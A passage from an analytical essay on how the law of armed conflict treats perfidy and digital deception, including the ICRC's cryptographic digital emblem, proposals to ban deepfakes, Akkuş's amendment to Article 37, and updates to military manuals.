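The first gap is in the text of Article 37. The ban does not cover property damage or, according to the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, operations whose effects occur only in cyberspace. Punishing attempted perfidy, as Corn proposes, would cover a failed ambush, but not an operation that was never meant to hurt anyone.

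### How the digital emblem would work

The ICRC began exploring a digital emblem with research institutions in 2020. After nearly four years of consultations, it chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), according to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust* describes the emblem as a set of cryptographic certificates that let one computer recognise another as protected.

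The certificates rely on digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can produce a given signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Suppose State B's military hospital wants to mark its servers:

1. State B's competent authority decides that the hospital may use the emblem. No international body has to approve the decision.
2. The hospital writes a short machine-readable statement that names the protected systems, and signs it. The authority signs another statement that vouches for the hospital's key.
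3. The hospital publishes the statements where other computers can find them. The engineers working on the standard plan to use the Domain Name System, the directory that computers consult to turn web names into numerical addresses.
4. State A's hackers come across one of the servers during an operation. Before they attack, their software looks for an emblem.
5. The software checks the signatures, whether the statement covers that server, and who vouched for the hospital. If the emblem is genuine, the hackers should leave the server alone.

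The fourth step must not alert the hospital, because hackers would stop checking if each check revealed an operation in progress. D'Cunha and Vignati call such a check "covert inspection" and compare it to looking at a painted red cross, which does not alert the people underneath.

#### How far the work has got

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes technical standards for the internet, is developing the common standard. An IETF draft of ADEM sets out the emblem's format and the system for deciding whom to trust. But the working group must first finish a list of uses and requirements, then a general architecture, before it moves on to a protocol. The IETF planned to have the requirements ready for final comments in November 2025. Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) were still revising them in *Digital Emblems* in June 2026.

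The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, opened two technical reports on the subject in December 2025, according to its standards arm, ITU-T. The ICRC launched a second phase of the Digital Emblem Project in Geneva on 9 July 2026. The launch's title referred to a move from legal protection "to operational practice", according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026).

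There is little evidence yet of how well the emblem works. Kwik and Wiese report in their Lieber Institute article that ADEM was tested at a CCDCOE exercise, but they give no results. A useful test would measure how often hackers working under pressure looked for the emblem, how often they missed it, and whether they could check it without revealing themselves. It should also include a team that tries to misuse the emblem.

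#### What the emblem cannot do

The emblem marks computer systems, not people or messages. A valid emblem on the ICRC's server does not prove that the woman on a video call works for the ICRC. It would not expose a deepfaked general or a false surrender either, because neither involves posing as a protected server.

The digital emblem also does not block attacks. The ICRC's advisers stress that it is not a cybersecurity tool, just as a painted red cross does not physically protect a building. A criminal gang could even use the emblems to find hospitals to extort, although many hospitals already give their names on their websites.

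The signatures make it hard for State A to copy the hospital's emblem onto its own server, because the hospital's statement does not cover that server. They do not stop State B from issuing an emblem to its own military headquarters, or from hiding military files on a marked hospital server. State A must therefore decide how far to trust an enemy authority. The physical emblem presents the same problem, because each party authorises its use for its own medical services.

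Armies must also avoid treating the emblem as a condition of protection. As Onishi explains, the red cross shows legal protection but does not create it, so a hospital without one remains protected. A small clinic whose staff have never heard of ADEM must not become a lawful target just because larger hospitals have adopted it. The emblem therefore only partly solves the problem of deceived machines. A weapon could use a valid signature as one reason to hold fire but could not treat every unsigned ambulance as hostile.

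Charities and journalists gain nothing directly. Ermert reports in *DIEM* that a dispute among engineers over how many kinds of organisation should benefit delayed the start of the standards work at a 2024 meeting in Dublin. The working group later told the ITU, in the IETF's *Reply to LS on initiation of two new work items*, that it would not define emblems that have no physical equivalent. Save the Children and journalists would therefore need physical emblems first, and many journalists do not want one. The technology may later cover existing signs for cultural property, civil defence, and dams and nuclear power stations.

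The digital emblem also needs a legal basis. D'Cunha and Vignati mention amending an existing treaty or adopting new provisions. AP I is a good precedent because it added light, radio and electronic signals after the ICRC concluded in the 1970s that visual emblems alone were no longer enough. Even before a treaty change, misusing the emblem might violate Article 38's ban on deliberately misusing internationally recognised protective signs. State A could reply that a technical standard does not amount to international recognition by states.

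All lawful ruses would remain available, because armies have no right to pose as hospitals or the ICRC. The likely objections are practical. Some states may not want to publish which of their networks are medical, and others may distrust a standard written mainly by engineers from technology companies.

### Banning deepfakes

In their 2020 article for the Lieber Institute, Jensen and Crockett suggest banning publicly available deepfakes in armed conflict, by treaty or customary law. They argue that such deepfakes destroy people's trust in what they see and can spread terror. They cite as precedents the treaties on poison gas (1925), biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993).

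The comparison with chemical weapons is weak. Nerve gas poisons people whatever its users intend, whereas a deepfake's harm depends on what it shows and who believes it. The 1936 convention on false broadcasts, which Nasu discusses in another Lieber Institute article, is a closer precedent, but few states joined it. A customary ban is even less likely, because deepfakes have already appeared on both sides of the war in Ukraine.

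The proposed ban on public deepfakes would also miss some perfidy and prohibit some lawful ruses. Redland's fake surrender video was perfidy, but the ban would not cover it because Redland sent it privately to the commander in Azure. The ban would cover a fake retreat order that an army posts on social media, which is ordinarily a ruse. Armies that use such ruses would object, and they could point out that Jensen and Crockett themselves expect lawful deepfakes to offer "significant military advantage".

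A narrower ban could cover only deepfakes that an army directs at civilians and expects will endanger them. It would prohibit few lawful ruses. But the worst examples, such as a forged order that sends families onto a shelled road, already break the rules.

### Filters, alibis, watermarks and verified channels

Jensen and Crockett's other ideas would make fakes easier to detect without banning them.

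Social media companies could filter or label deepfakes. This might slow the spread of a fake that targets the public, but it would do nothing about a cloned voice on a military radio. Filters also make mistakes, and in a war a wrong label can discredit evidence of a real atrocity. The companies would probably object to the cost, and free-speech groups would probably object to giving the companies that power.

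Phone location data could provide leaders and soldiers with alibis. If a video shows a general in one city while his phone was in another, his staff can quickly expose the fake. However, the enemy could use the same data to target him. He could safely release it only after he had moved, and by then his troops might already have obeyed the fake. Jensen and Crockett mention the risk to privacy but not the risk of helping the enemy target someone.

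Jensen and Crockett use "watermarking" to mean certifying genuine footage so that viewers can recognise trusted sources. This barely restricts lawful ruses, because a forger can leave the mark out. Watermarking helps only if audiences learn to distrust important messages that lack a mark, but a real commander may have to speak over a damaged radio that cannot carry one. Jensen and Crockett think common use could quickly turn watermarking into customary law. That is optimistic, because companies and armies can adopt a technical habit without believing the law requires it.

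Verified channels are the most practical of these proposals. A government could tell residents in advance that every real evacuation order will come through both a particular service and local sirens. An army could likewise require its soldiers to confirm surrenders and ceasefires through a second channel. A state can do this without its enemy's agreement, and IHL already assumes that armies will guard against ruses.

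Hackers can still take over a trusted channel, as they did with Ukraine 24's website and with Russian broadcasters. A verified service therefore needs a backup that does not depend on the same network. The service must also work during blackouts, because otherwise the people in most danger will be the least able to check whether a message is real.

### Rewriting Article 37

Akkuş proposes the most detailed treaty change, a new example of perfidy numbered Article 37(1)(e). It would cover deliberately deceptive digital communications that encourage false beliefs about "the perpetrators' actual military intentions", whether sent to enemy forces, populations or governments.

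This would cover most digital ruses, because armies usually deceive to hide their intentions. But it would miss some of the impersonations that worry people most. The table is based on the assumption that each deception leads to the death of enemy soldiers.

| Deception | Current law | Akkuş's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Digital radio traffic suggests an attack in the north, but the attack comes in the south | Ruse | Perfidy |
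| Dummy tanks create the same impression | Ruse | Ruse, since no message is sent |
| A deepfaked enemy general orders his own troops to retreat into an ambush | Ruse | Probably still a ruse, because the lie concerns his intentions and not the attacker's |
| An army falsely offers to surrender and opens fire | Perfidy | Perfidy |

Under the proposal, an army could pretend to attack with plywood tanks but not with a digital message. Misinformation would also stay on the list of permitted ruses in Article 37(2), so the same message could count as both perfidy and a permitted ruse. The proposal would still leave a gap for perfidy that does not kill, injure or capture anyone, because the article's opening ban covers only those outcomes and would not change.

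The accompanying enforcement rule is worse. It would allow lethal force in response to some deceptive messages, and it cites as authority Article 3(2) of the First Geneva Convention, which requires the parties to collect and care for the wounded and sick. The rule also refers to an item (f) that does not exist in the proposed list.

The part of Akkuş's proposal worth keeping is the express statement that a state must review new deceptive technologies under Article 36. This would settle whether an impersonation tool needs a review, and it would not restrict lawful ruses if it were separated from the new definition of perfidy.

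Armies that teach soldiers to send bogus messages would strongly oppose the definition, and an amendment would bind only states that accepted it. Akkuş calls the recommendations "entirely aspirational". A more careful amendment could say that a synthetic voice, image or signal can feign protected status. States that accepted it could still use every lawful ruse, but it would mostly confirm what Article 37 already means.

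### A right to cognitive liberty

Human rights law might protect civilians whom the ban on perfidy does not cover. *Emerging Need to Regulate Deepfakes in International Law*, published in the Journal of Cybersecurity in 2025, is associated with the idea of a right to cognitive liberty, broadly a person's freedom to form thoughts without manipulation by others. A government that frightened a city with a fake nuclear warning could violate this right even if nobody was injured.

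The first difficulty is that human rights treaties mainly govern how a state treats people under its control. Akkuş notes that international courts usually ask whether a state effectively controls the territory or person concerned, and that this test would probably exclude disinformation sent abroad. Some scholars propose wider tests, but these are not established law. The right would therefore probably not protect State B's civilians from State A's fake warning, although they need that protection most.

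The second difficulty is deciding what counts as manipulation. Wartime propaganda, advertising and election campaigns all try to influence how people think. According to Gooden, Costa Rica acknowledges that measures against disinformation can restrict the freedom to receive and share information. A government could use a vague right to cognitive liberty to justify censoring its critics.

How much the right would restrict lawful ruses depends on whether soldiers have it too. If they do, a dummy airfield would interfere with a pilot's thinking as much as a deepfake does. Limiting the right to civilians would avoid that result, but the right would then overlap heavily with the ban on terror and the duty of constant care, which are less ambitious but already bind armies in war.

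### Filling the gap with good faith

Onishi tries to close the gap for perfidy without casualties by interpreting existing law. International law recognises good faith as a general principle, and one part of it is a doctrine called abuse of rights. A state abuses a right if it exercises it for a purpose the right was not meant to serve, to someone else's detriment. Onishi takes four signs of abuse from Robert Kolb:

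- an intent to harm;
- use of a power for the wrong purpose;
- arbitrary, unreasonable or fraudulent conduct;
- harm to the community that outweighs the interest of the party using the right.

These signs fit the hackers who use a false medical identity to wipe an army's servers. They intend harm, exploit a protection meant for the sick, and do it by fraud. They also make real medical systems less credible, which could endanger far more people than the operation helps.

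Playing dead only to survive involves no intent to harm, so Onishi calls it "benign perfidy" and would leave it lawful. The false surrender that lets State A's troops escape is harder to classify, because it saves their lives but also gives State A a military advantage.

The approach does not restrict ordinary ruses, since they do not exploit legal protection. But it could restrict spying and sabotage in civilian disguise. The United States would probably object, because its forces' handbook permits some of this.

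The strongest objection to a wider ban concerns consent. States chose the narrow text deliberately, and a judge can apply it without finding a gap to fill, so a wider ban might impose a rule that states had rejected. Onishi accepts this objection as "a valid criticism". The International Court of Justice's view that good faith does not create obligations by itself also supports it.

Good faith is more convincing as a guide to unclear words. A tribunal deciding whether "confidence" includes an army's reliance on its software could reasonably choose the reading that keeps medical signals trustworthy. It should not use the principle to convict someone of a crime that is not in the statute, because people are entitled to know in advance what they can be imprisoned for.

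### Is existing law enough?

Many governments want states to apply existing rules to cyber operations in general and see little need for another treaty. They have a good case for AI impersonation, because Article 37 mentions no technology. Its distinction between a false surrender and a false order applies whether a human impersonator or a machine speaks the words.

New negotiations could also make the law worse. Governments might use them to reopen the old compromise on perfidy, for example by dropping capture from the ban. Some of the states pressing hardest for a binding cyber treaty have, according to the Stimson Center, always challenged the relevance of IHL in cyberspace, so they would be unlikely to support a stronger ban. The small number of treachery trials suggests that enforcement is a bigger problem than gaps in the rules.

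This argument fails for perfidy that only destroys property, because the text of existing law does not cover it. It also assumes too readily that the law on deceived machines is settled. The Tallinn experts disagreed about this in 2017, and armies now rely much more on software that can mistake a protected label for a real hospital. A drone operator who is told only that existing law applies still does not know which reading of it to follow.

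States could settle much of this by updating their military manuals. A manual needs no international vote, and it gives soldiers an answer before a court has one. The Pentagon changed its guidance on journalists within about a year of the first version's publication, which shows how quickly this can happen. A careful state could add four short rules:

- A red cross on a screen counts as the emblem, as do the words "Red Cross" in an official message.
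- Using a false protected signal to make an unsupervised weapon hold fire counts as inviting an adversary's confidence.
- The duty of constant care covers false messages to civilians when they support a military operation.
- Troops must not pose as aid workers from a real or invented organisation, even if they expect no casualties.

These rules would not affect false orders, bogus radio traffic or stolen passwords. The last rule would have a real drawback, since it would forbid another Operation Jaque. The United States would resist the third, because its Law of War Manual, as Akkuş describes it, allows non-violent operations meant to influence enemy civilians. American lawyers could accept a duty to reduce the danger from such messages without agreeing that they are unlawful.

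A manual cannot bind other states, and a government may say that its manual does not represent its official view of the law. Coalition partners with different manuals would need to agree on a common rule before an operation. If several states adopted the same wording, though, lawyers could cite it as evidence of how those states read Article 37. A state can go further than the treaty on perfidy without casualties by ordering its own forces never to fake a medical identity, whatever the target.
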